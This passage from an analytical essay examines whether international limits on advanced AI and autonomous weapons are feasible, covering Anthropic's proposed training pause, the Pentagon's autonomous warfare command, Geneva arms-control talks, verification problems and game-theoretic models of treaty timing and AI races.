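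Anthropic's own behaviour suggests roughly how much more restraint a company will accept when its rivals are bound by the same rule. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. He asks Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is adopting alone. His proposals would also let regulators block the training or use of models that fail safety standards, including Anthropic's.

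Sceptics doubt that any of this hurts Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can confirm the original training date. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that when rules are aimed at companies with large legal teams, the incumbents write them and everyone else is shut out.

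The criticism about checking is the stronger one. Outside evaluators were supposed to solve that problem, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after their initial training, and has suggested that companies use this measure to set a common pace. Companies would still have to report their own figures honestly. Le Pogam's objection does not show that the rules would be bad, because a rule can protect incumbents and still reduce the danger.

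Support for a common rule among American companies has not yet become support for binding international limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for American law and favours coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. The Toda Peace Institute, which wants a UN process on verification, argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that his approach is too narrow for risks on the scale he describes.

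A domestic law could change what the companies want. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day wait is equal to a quarter to a half of that lead. In practice, companies would lose less of their lead than that, because they could continue other work while they waited. But once American companies had to wait, each would gain from a rule that made Chinese companies wait too, much as American producers of ozone-depleting chemicals came to prefer an international rule to a national one. This gives advocates of a treaty a reason to support domestic rules first, even weak ones.

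The same reasoning may not lead the companies to support a full pause. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might develop the technology first, it has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. A verified agreement that included China would address only the first reason. Thezvi has asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and suspects that he would not.

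## Does military use of AI put arms control out of reach?

A domestic law that puts their profits at risk might lead AI companies to want a rule that also binds their foreign rivals. Armed forces are harder to persuade, because an army that accepts a limit risks losing a war if its enemy cheats.

Some people think military adoption is closing the window for cooperation because armed forces come to depend on systems that work. Planners write budgets and doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight) around a system, and governments create commands to run it. The officers in those commands then have careers and funding to protect. By that point, they argue, a limit on the system looks like disarmament.

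### Drones, budgets and a new command

Dependence is probably greatest in Ukraine, which turned to cheap drones because Russia had more armour and aircraft. Drones now cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). An army in that position could not give them up without putting more of its own soldiers in danger. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit makes the same case for buying autonomous systems, promising in *Autonomous Warfare* to "substitute machines, fires and electrons for our troops in harm's way". A minister who accepted a limit would have to explain why soldiers should go back to doing the dangerous work.

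For 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. If funded in full, the request would increase the group's budget nearly 240-fold.

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019. Each of the armed services will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had already created its own autonomous warfare command in April (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

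The national command is still a concept, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and Hegseth wants to establish it by October 2027. The president can establish it himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders set deadlines two months after the announcement. They plan to propose a commander by early January, but support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

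A Senate committee has drafted its own version, with a separate budget line and dedicated career fields, which would give officers a personal stake in autonomous weapons. But commands can close, as the first US Space Command, created in 1985, did in 2002 before Trump re-established it. The leaders of the new project also say that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems they cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If they mean it, the command may be much more willing to give up a particular drone than autonomy itself.

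China's official documents show similar aims. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Xi's report to the Communist Party congress in 2022 called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, VOA reports. An army that relied on this speed would lose an advantage under a rule requiring slower human review, even if it kept all its weapons. Published doctrine does not show how much of this China's army has achieved.

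Each country's preparations also give its rivals a reason to prepare. A witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a specialised Russian command had sped up attacks on artillery and supply hubs, and cited this as evidence that organisation matters as much as technology.

Two facts count against the idea that military adoption of AI explains the resistance to limits. The United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons for years before Hegseth proposed a command, so the command can't be the original cause. And in November 2026, Ukraine was among the countries that supported, or were at least open to, a new protocol on such weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. Ukraine depends on drones, but people still control most of them. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without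 operators while humans keep the decision to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukraine can therefore support limits on weapons that choose their own targets without giving up the drones it relies on.

### When inspection gives too much away

Even if two armies want a limit, each needs to know that the other is complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see can also help its enemies attack it. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even though both would save money by arming less. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold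 War.

The payoffs in Gan's game can illustrate the problem, although Coe and Vaynman use a different model. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches 32%. If the chance of catching a cheat equals the share of a country's military software that inspectors see, they must see 32% of it. If revealing all of it would mean a security loss of 3, revealing 32% would mean a loss of about 1, and the pause is still worthwhile. If the full loss would be 6, revealing 32% would mean a loss of 1.9, and the country is better off racing.

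Software can make compliance harder to verify and inspections riskier for the country being inspected. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing how to defeat the missiles. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step after the inspectors leave. To know what the drone would do, inspectors might need its code and trained model. A rival with that access could copy the system or look for inputs that fool it.

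Arms-control negotiators have solved easier versions of the problem of verifying compliance without exposing secrets. New START let each side cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The AI equivalent would be a device that confirms what a chip is doing without revealing the model it runs, but according to Barnett, only prototypes exist so far.

Limits on frontier AI are easier to check than limits on drones, because inspectors can look for large data centres instead of reading code. Military use still makes verification difficult. If a treaty exempted military data centres, they would be the obvious place to exceed the limits. If it covered them, inspectors would have to enter some of the most secret buildings in either country. Governments could reduce the problem by counting chips at the factory and capping the number each army receives, but they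 still would not know whether an army was using its chips to sort satellite images or to train a more capable model.

### Is it easier to ban a weapon before armies have it?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) thinks early bans work better. Its example is blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995, before armies used them widely. It warns that the dangers of autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once the weapons are widely deployed.

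| Weapon | How far adoption had gone | What states agreed | Military value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Prototypes, little use | Ban, 1995 | Low |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | Tested, then deployed during the talks | No limit in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement | High |
| Chemical weapons | Decades of use and stockpiling | Ban on use in 1925, on possession in 1993 | Low against troops with protective equipment |
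| Anti-personnel landmines | Decades of use | Ban in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China | Moderate |

As with blinding lasers, governments had an early chance to limit multiple-warhead missiles. The United States first tested them in 1968 and began strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union in November 1969. The Senate urged a mutual halt in April 1970, but the United States started deploying the missiles that June. Washington offered a ban on testing and deployment, but only with inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was sure to refuse. Moscow offered a ban on production and deployment that would have let it keep testing and so catch up. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union tested its own version the following year.

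Early action failed there because the weapon was valuable, the United States was ahead, and satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The laser ban has held without inspections. It was easy to accept because it covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

Chemical weapons and landmines show that wide use does not rule out a ban. By 1993 the United States and the Soviet Union had decided to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspected states to cover sensitive equipment. Campaigners achieved the landmine ban by leaving the UN's consensus process. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States never joined the landmine treaty but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. States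 can also come to value a banned weapon again. ThePrint reports that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats.

In these four cases, military value predicts the result better than timing does. This is weak evidence, because there are only four cases and a weapon's value is easier to judge afterwards. Timing may also affect value. Armies might have found good uses for blinding lasers if the ban had come ten years later, but there is no way to check.

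AI that finds and attacks targets looks more like the multiple-warhead missile, since it is valuable in current wars and hard to observe from outside. Letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons is closer to the blinding laser, because it offers little advantage and frightens both sides. The argument for acting early is therefore most useful for limits on machine launch decisions, and a quick success there would be little evidence of whether states will accept limits on autonomous targeting.

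### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the laser ban, is also the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. All 128 of its members must agree to any decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference in November was the last realistic chance to meet that deadline.

Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). WGCU reports that France and Germany wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 reports that they preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

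The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

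UN talks on AI weapons have made some progress. The previous mandate, from 2023, asked experts only for elements of a possible instrument, and they produced a draft set that, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), reflects areas where members' views have converged. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was a little harsh when he complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed merely to talk for a fourteenth year. In negotiating the extension, the United States proposed five years to draft non-binding guidelines but accepted two years with the legal form left open. Diplomats said American delegates looked for a compromise while Russia deliberately stalled.

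The content may have become weaker, though. In late September, RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had removed from a draft the requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike. If that change survives, the experts could finish on time with an instrument that lacks the limit campaigners most want.

Support outside the convention has barely changed. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* records that 164 states backed the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In October 2026, 163 states backed a stronger request, a call to negotiate an instrument. Most governments therefore show no sign of losing interest, and the obstacle is a few states that have the technology.

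Campaigners could seek a treaty outside the convention, as they did with landmines. Those states could not block it, but they would probably not join it either. The treaty might still put pressure on them, as the landmine ban seems to have done on the United States, but it could not reassure the United States about Russia or China.

The next two years will test whether military adoption makes governments less willing to compromise. The US Army plans to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles faster by its 2028 financial year, which ends before the experts' two years do. If Washington then rejects language it could accept in 2026 and cites systems already in service as the reason, military adoption will be a more convincing explanation than it is now.

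### What counts as human control?

Pledges on military AI have lost their two most important signatories, the United States and China. Both were among the more than 60 countries that endorsed a call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the resulting text and China did not. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves when facing adversaries. This is evidence that the window for cooperation is narrowing, although the texts also became more detailed, which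 makes them harder to sign.

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. It is narrow and cannot be verified, but neither side has an obvious reason to break it.

The understanding reached in Shenzhen two years later is broader, but less firm. In a single interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single vehicle to attack, but the second might not. No written statement shows which version Xi accepted.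 In Geneva that week, American diplomats mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control, but still declined to support a binding treaty.

Existing policies do not settle what human involvement means. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike. In 2022 China proposed banning autonomous weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so the ban would do little to restrict China.

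Speed can also make the phrase meaningless. The Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, according to Antena 3. If one officer had approved them all, each would have received less than 90 seconds of attention. In practice many officers share the work, but the time per target still determines whether they evaluate each strike or just approve it. Inspectors could not tell the difference from outside, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

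Liao supports the Shenzhen understanding but wants governments to specify which decisions must stay with people, since commanders under wartime pressure may otherwise defer to AI. Washington and Beijing could list these decisions without opening any software to inspection. They could start with nuclear launch, which they have already agreed must stay with people, and then define "major".

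## Is it easier to agree before anyone knows who will lead?

Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on which military decisions must stay with people if neither knew whose army would lose more by complying. Social scientists call this ignorance a veil of uncertainty, and some think it makes fair rules easier to accept. If they are right, an AI agreement gets harder as it becomes clearer who will lead, even if the technology spreads no further and armies buy nothing new.

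The idea comes from the economics of constitutions. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how people with conflicting interests could agree unanimously on rules for making decisions. Someone choosing a rule for hundreds of future votes cannot know whether they will usually be in the majority or the minority, so they have a reason to pick a rule that treats both tolerably. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan named this the "veil of uncertainty" in 1985, and argued that people are less sure how a rule will affect them when it is general and long-lasting.

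The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea to international relations. Young's *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) treats the making of international rules as bargaining, with examples from natural resources and the environment. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he distinguishes the veil of uncertainty from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls imagined people who do not know their own place in society, whereas Young's states know who they are but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect them over time. For AI, the thickness of the veil therefore depends on how well governments can predict who will lead.

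### Dividing a prize

Suppose two states race for a prize worth 10, and racing costs each of them 2. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so both would rather stop racing and take 5 each. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 7 and its rival expects −1, so the leader refuses an equal split. The leader prefers racing to an equal split whenever its chance of winning is above 70%, because racing is then worth more than 5 to it.

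The main objection is that the split need not be equal. Racing wastes 4 in total, so both states can do better by sharing the 10, with more going to the stronger one. At 90 to 10, a split of 7.5 to 2.5 gives both more than racing does.

The objection is right, but odds of 90 to 10 are an awkward example. At those odds the follower expects −1 from racing, so it would do better to drop out. The leader would then net at least 8, so it would refuse a split that gave it 7.5. It would accept that split only if the follower were willing to race at a loss, perhaps because the follower feared domination by the winner. At 75 to 25, the leader expects 5.5 from racing and the follower 0.5, so the follower has a reason to race and both would prefer a split of 6.5 to 3.5.

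Knowing who leads blocks an agreement only if the parties cannot adjust what each side gets, or do not believe they will get it. In an AI agreement, this seems adjustable. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and it lasted until Japan left at the end of 1936. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons and promised the rest help with civilian nuclear energy. An AI agreement could similarly set different compute caps for different states. Even a pause with the same terms for everyone would be unequal, because the leader would stop while ahead.

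The harder condition is that each state must believe its partner will keep the deal. The figures here assume that a state gets nothing if its partner cheats. At even odds, each state needs to be at least 60% sure that its partner will keep an equal split (3 ÷ 5). At odds of 75 to 25, with a split of 6.5 to 3.5, the follower needs to be only 14% sure, but the leader needs to be 85% sure (5.5 ÷ 6.5). The leader would need about 9.2 of the 10 for 60% to be enough again. Once everyone knows who leads, the leader needs the most reassurance and is likely to ask for intrusive inspections.

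Payment also has to leave the race unchanged. The leader could offer chips, access to models or safety methods, but these might help its rival catch up. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a state that leads, or is thought to lead, may refuse to cooperate for this reason. Trade concessions are safer, and the two governments already bargain over them. Ng reports that Trump and Xi's earlier meetings produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs. But even if one side received the whole $30 billion, it would be about 4% of what four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

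A promise to share the winnings afterwards is weaker still. No court could hold a state with a decisive military advantage to its promise, the way courts hold companies to contracts. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes this kind of commitment problem, in which a state may reject every possible division of the gains because it fears what its partner will do with the extra strength. He found little evidence of this fear in the trade disputes that other scholars had used to illustrate it. The fear is more plausible for AI, where the gains could include military power.

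### Signing before the stakes are clear

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) contains the best-known formal argument for early talks. In its model, three countries decide whether to join a treaty to cut pollution. They have the same costs but gain different amounts from cleaner air. All three sign if they negotiate before they learn their gains, but if they wait until afterward, a treaty of all three never holds.

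Suppose, for example, that cutting y units of pollution costs a country y²/2, and that each unit cut by anyone is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Before they learn which is which, each expects a unit to be worth 2. The best treaty has each country cut 6 units, or 18 in all, so each expects 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. A country that left would also expect 18, because its gain from cutting less and its loss from the others cutting less would cancel out. The treaty therefore holds if we assume that an indifferent country stays.

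The same treaty looks very different once the countries know their gains.

| Value of each unit cut | Payoff in the treaty | Payoff from leaving the other two | Payoff with no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 54 | 51 | 29 |

The country that gains least leaves. The other two do not form a treaty either, because the middle country would get 9.5 in a treaty of two and 10 without one. Learning the facts reduces the three countries' total payoff by almost half, and Na and Shin conclude that better scientific information can do harm.

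A three-party treaty is fragile if its members would do equally well by leaving. Uncertainty about who will gain more helps more when there are two parties, which is the more likely number for AI. Suppose one country will value each unit at 1 and the other at 3, but neither knows which it will be. Each expects 8 from a treaty and 6 from leaving it. Once they know, the country that gains less gets 0 in the treaty and 3.5 outside it.

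Payments can reverse the result here too. In the table, the three countries would need a total of 51 to stay in the treaty, which produces 54, so the country that gains most can pay the one that gains least to stay. Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, a 2010 extension of the model, shows that with payments and ten or more countries, the expected total is higher if countries learn before they sign. Differences between countries then help, because the treaty can assign each cut to whichever country can make it most cheaply and share the savings.

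They also find that uncertainty helps only when it is about who will gain. When it is about the size of the common benefit, learning first never lowers the total. Governments are unsure both who will lead in AI and how dangerous it is, and only the first kind of uncertainty helps in this way.

Studies disagree about how general the original result is. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extends it to any number of countries and finds no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. Finus and Pintassilgo find that the timing does matter when there are no payments between countries. In their model, if countries sign first and set their cuts after they learn their gains, the treaty is as large as if they had never learned them. An AI treaty could copy this by settling membership and inspections now and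 the limits later.

### How long should the rules last?

Brennan and Buchanan's argument suggests making rules permanent, because nobody can predict who will gain from them in fifty years. Fearon's model suggests that permanence could delay agreement. Two states prefer different deals, and both hold out until one gives in. Only then do they start to cooperate and watch for cheating. A longer future makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes getting the preferred deal more valuable, so both hold out longer.

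If the better deal is worth 1 a year, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and both discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay is one year when neither gives in at once. The delay is two years if they discount by only 5%, and five years if they discount by 10% but lose only 1 a year without an agreement. A government that sees little harm in racing can therefore wait a long time for better terms.

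Uncertainty about a rival's patience makes this worse. Suppose each state loses between 1 and 2 a year without an agreement, and knows its own loss but not its rival's. At the 10% rate, a state that loses 1.9 is prepared to hold out for about six months, and one that loses 1.1 for 17 years, because holding out is the only convincing way to show that it can. Not knowing a rival's loss is different from the veil of uncertainty, and it delays agreement.

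Fearon concedes that much depends on there being only two possible deals. Where states can propose any compromise, bargaining theory gives no clear answer. But in his model, states settle faster when the gains from cooperating will soon disappear, so a window that both sides believe is closing could speed up a deal. The deadline has to be believable. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, a similar deadline lapsed repeatedly. Trump and Xi have already extended their trade truce to 10 January, so that date puts less pressure on them.

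Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, proposes that states that do not know how an agreement will divide the gains can sign for a limited term, learn from experience and renegotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed this pattern. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, with regular review conferences, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Two features of the model fit AI badly. In the model, renegotiation reflects what the parties have learned but not changes in their bargaining power, which AI could alter enormously. Koremenos also finds that renegotiation is worth less when it is hard to separate the agreement's effects from those of other events. If a pause holds for three years and no disaster happens, neither side will know whether the pause prevented one.

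Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a similar design for AI. The limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke thinks the main drawback of a fixed term is that developers who expect the limits to lapse will spend the last months preparing to restart.

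An agreement signed before either side knows whom it favours also tends to reveal the answer. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that favour one side, where neither knows which side until disputes arise and either can leave at any time. A member quits once it is convinced that the agreement favours the other side. Vague terms slow this learning and so prolong the agreement. That may help the Shenzhen understanding on military AI survive, but a limit on frontier AI needs precise terms and inspections, which would soon reveal which side the limit favours.

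### Does it help to see a rival's position?

Without an agreement, knowing who leads also affects how dangerous the race is. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of teams that can move faster by neglecting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that they solved it for teams that know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. Surprisingly, they concluded that the danger increases when teams know more about capabilities.

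In a version with two teams, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. A team's payoff is zero if its rival wins or a disaster occurs.

If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each has an even chance of winning. A little more safety makes winning more valuable but less likely. The two effects balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can keep its safety level only as high as its lead, because with any more its rival could win by abandoning safety. Capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, so the average lead is one third and the average risk is 67%.

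The risk varies widely around the average. It is 90% when the lead is 0.1 and 20% when the lead is 0.8. In the quarter of cases where the lead is more than 0.5, publishing the capabilities makes the race safer. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) also find two opposing effects. A team that learns it is far ahead or far behind can be more careful, while a team that learns the race is close takes less care. Which effect is larger depends partly on how decisive a small lead is.

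People who are far behind may behave less safely than the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices had a higher immediate payoff and moved them along faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices. Only the person who took the risk suffered the setback, so a government that shared the damage with the rest of the world might take more risks.

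These results suggest that a race is most dangerous when it is close and each side can see the other's progress, which is also when both sides would gain most from a deal. They concern how the sides behave during a race, and do not show whether an agreement is likely.

### Who thinks they are ahead?

Both governments seem to accept that the United States leads today. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to face up to its gaps in AI, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. Independent measures show a much smaller lead, and Finke assumes about seven months. That figure depends on what companies have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) bases its race model on the fact that rivals see each other's systems only after a delay. If each side may be holding back two months of progress, an apparent seven-month lead could be five months or nine.

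Who will lead in AI several years from now is less certain than who leads today. Forecasts of when AI will become decisive vary widely, even within the AI Futures Project. Suppose the United States leads by seven months now and the lead drifts at random, with a typical change of six months in a year. The United States would then have an 88% chance of leading a year from now, but only 72% after four years, which is close to the 70% at which an equal split becomes acceptable in the prize example. The six-month figure is a guess, and the lead may be steadier than that, since the United States has far more compute than China in the Europe 2031 forecast.

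Uncertainty about who will lead makes agreement easier only if the governments themselves are unsure. Suppose winning is worth 10, each side would spend 2 on racing, and each puts its own chance of winning at 80%. Each then expects 6 from racing, even if an outsider would call the race even, and no division of 10 gives both of them 6. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 140% or less.

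American confidence has blocked arms control before. In a June 1955 memo, US secretary of state John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that this gave Washington bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out in the belief that Moscow would have to give in first. Dulles turned out to be right about the Soviet economy, but only after more than thirty years.

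Trump's confidence in the American lead looks similar. Roussel and colleagues suggest that near-certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident leader to race. Since 2017, China's official plan has been to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. We can't tell from either government's public claims what odds it privately assumes, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Less confidence might not lead to agreement either, because of the fear of being overtaken that Qian describes.

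Shared testing, like the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, could reduce overconfidence. If Beijing trusted the results, the two sides' estimates would move closer together and a deal might become possible, though it would probably favour the United States.

For some agreements, it is harder to predict which side will benefit. Nobody knows which country's AI system will next break into the other's infrastructure, so both have a reason to want a working incident line. It is also harder to predict who will lead at more distant dates. On the same guess about drift, an American lead of seven months has a 68% chance of surviving the six years that the AI Futures Project's Plan A leaves between signing and pausing. Both sides might therefore accept equal terms at signing, but they would have six years to learn who was ahead, and the leader could withdraw before the pause began.

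## Will clearer risks make agreement easier later?

Over the same six years, both governments would also learn more about how dangerous advanced AI is. People who expect agreement to get easier are counting on that. Their argument needs four things to be true:

1. Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous will grow.
2. The governments that matter will believe it.
3. They will see a danger they share with their rivals, not an advantage to seize first.
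4. They will still have time to agree and act.

Chatham House expects durable rules only once "the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination". It says AI is still a small part of the world economy and a side issue for most decision-makers, but it expects their attention to grow within about two years. Kitsch Liao told VOA that AI mistakes will keep costing lives "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", although he wants governments to work out beforehand how such errors could start or widen a war. Some advocates of joint international control over compute also expect a political window to open as the dangers of racing become apparent, and they want a coalition of willing states to be ready when it does.

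The economist Richard Cooper argued in 1989 that countries solve a common problem only after they have largely settled the facts (cited in Kolstad and Ulph, 2008, *Learning and international environmental agreements*). His example was public health. Governments first met in 1851 to agree on quarantine rules for cholera and other diseases, but their experts disagreed about how cholera spread. No convention took effect until the 1890s, after Robert Koch had identified the bacterium. Cholera was an easier case than AI in one respect, because governments did not see it as a source of military advantage.

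Chatham House itself gives a reason to doubt that governments will believe the evidence. Public trust in scientific institutions has fallen, and the companies that carry out most technical evaluations of AI have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Governments therefore disagree about what counts as credible evidence, and Chatham House thinks they cannot reach agreements without a shared assessment of the risks. In that case, a crisis would lead to agreement only if it were clear enough to convince officials who distrust one another's experts.

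### Knowing where the danger begins

Laboratory experiments suggest that even if governments come to believe AI could cause a catastrophe, this may not be enough to make them cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

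If everyone buys 15 chips, the group just reaches 150. A player who then buys one fewer saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody wants to cut back. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as a situation in which "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The experiment compared four versions of the game, with ten groups in each.

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought by a group |
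|---|---|---|
| The threshold (150) and the loss (€15) | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The threshold, but only that the loss was between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The loss, but only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Only the two ranges | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not hurt cooperation in the game, but uncertainty about how many chips would prevent it severely damaged cooperation. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, one more chip lowered the risk by only one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also received the €0.05 paid to every member for each chip, but an expensive chip cost €1. Each player therefore did better by not buying expensive chips, even though each of the ten would have been €14 better off if everyone had bought all 20 of their chips than if nobody had bought any.

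The players who didn't know the threshold still proposed an ambitious average target of 166 chips and pledged almost 16 each, but they bought fewer than eight each.

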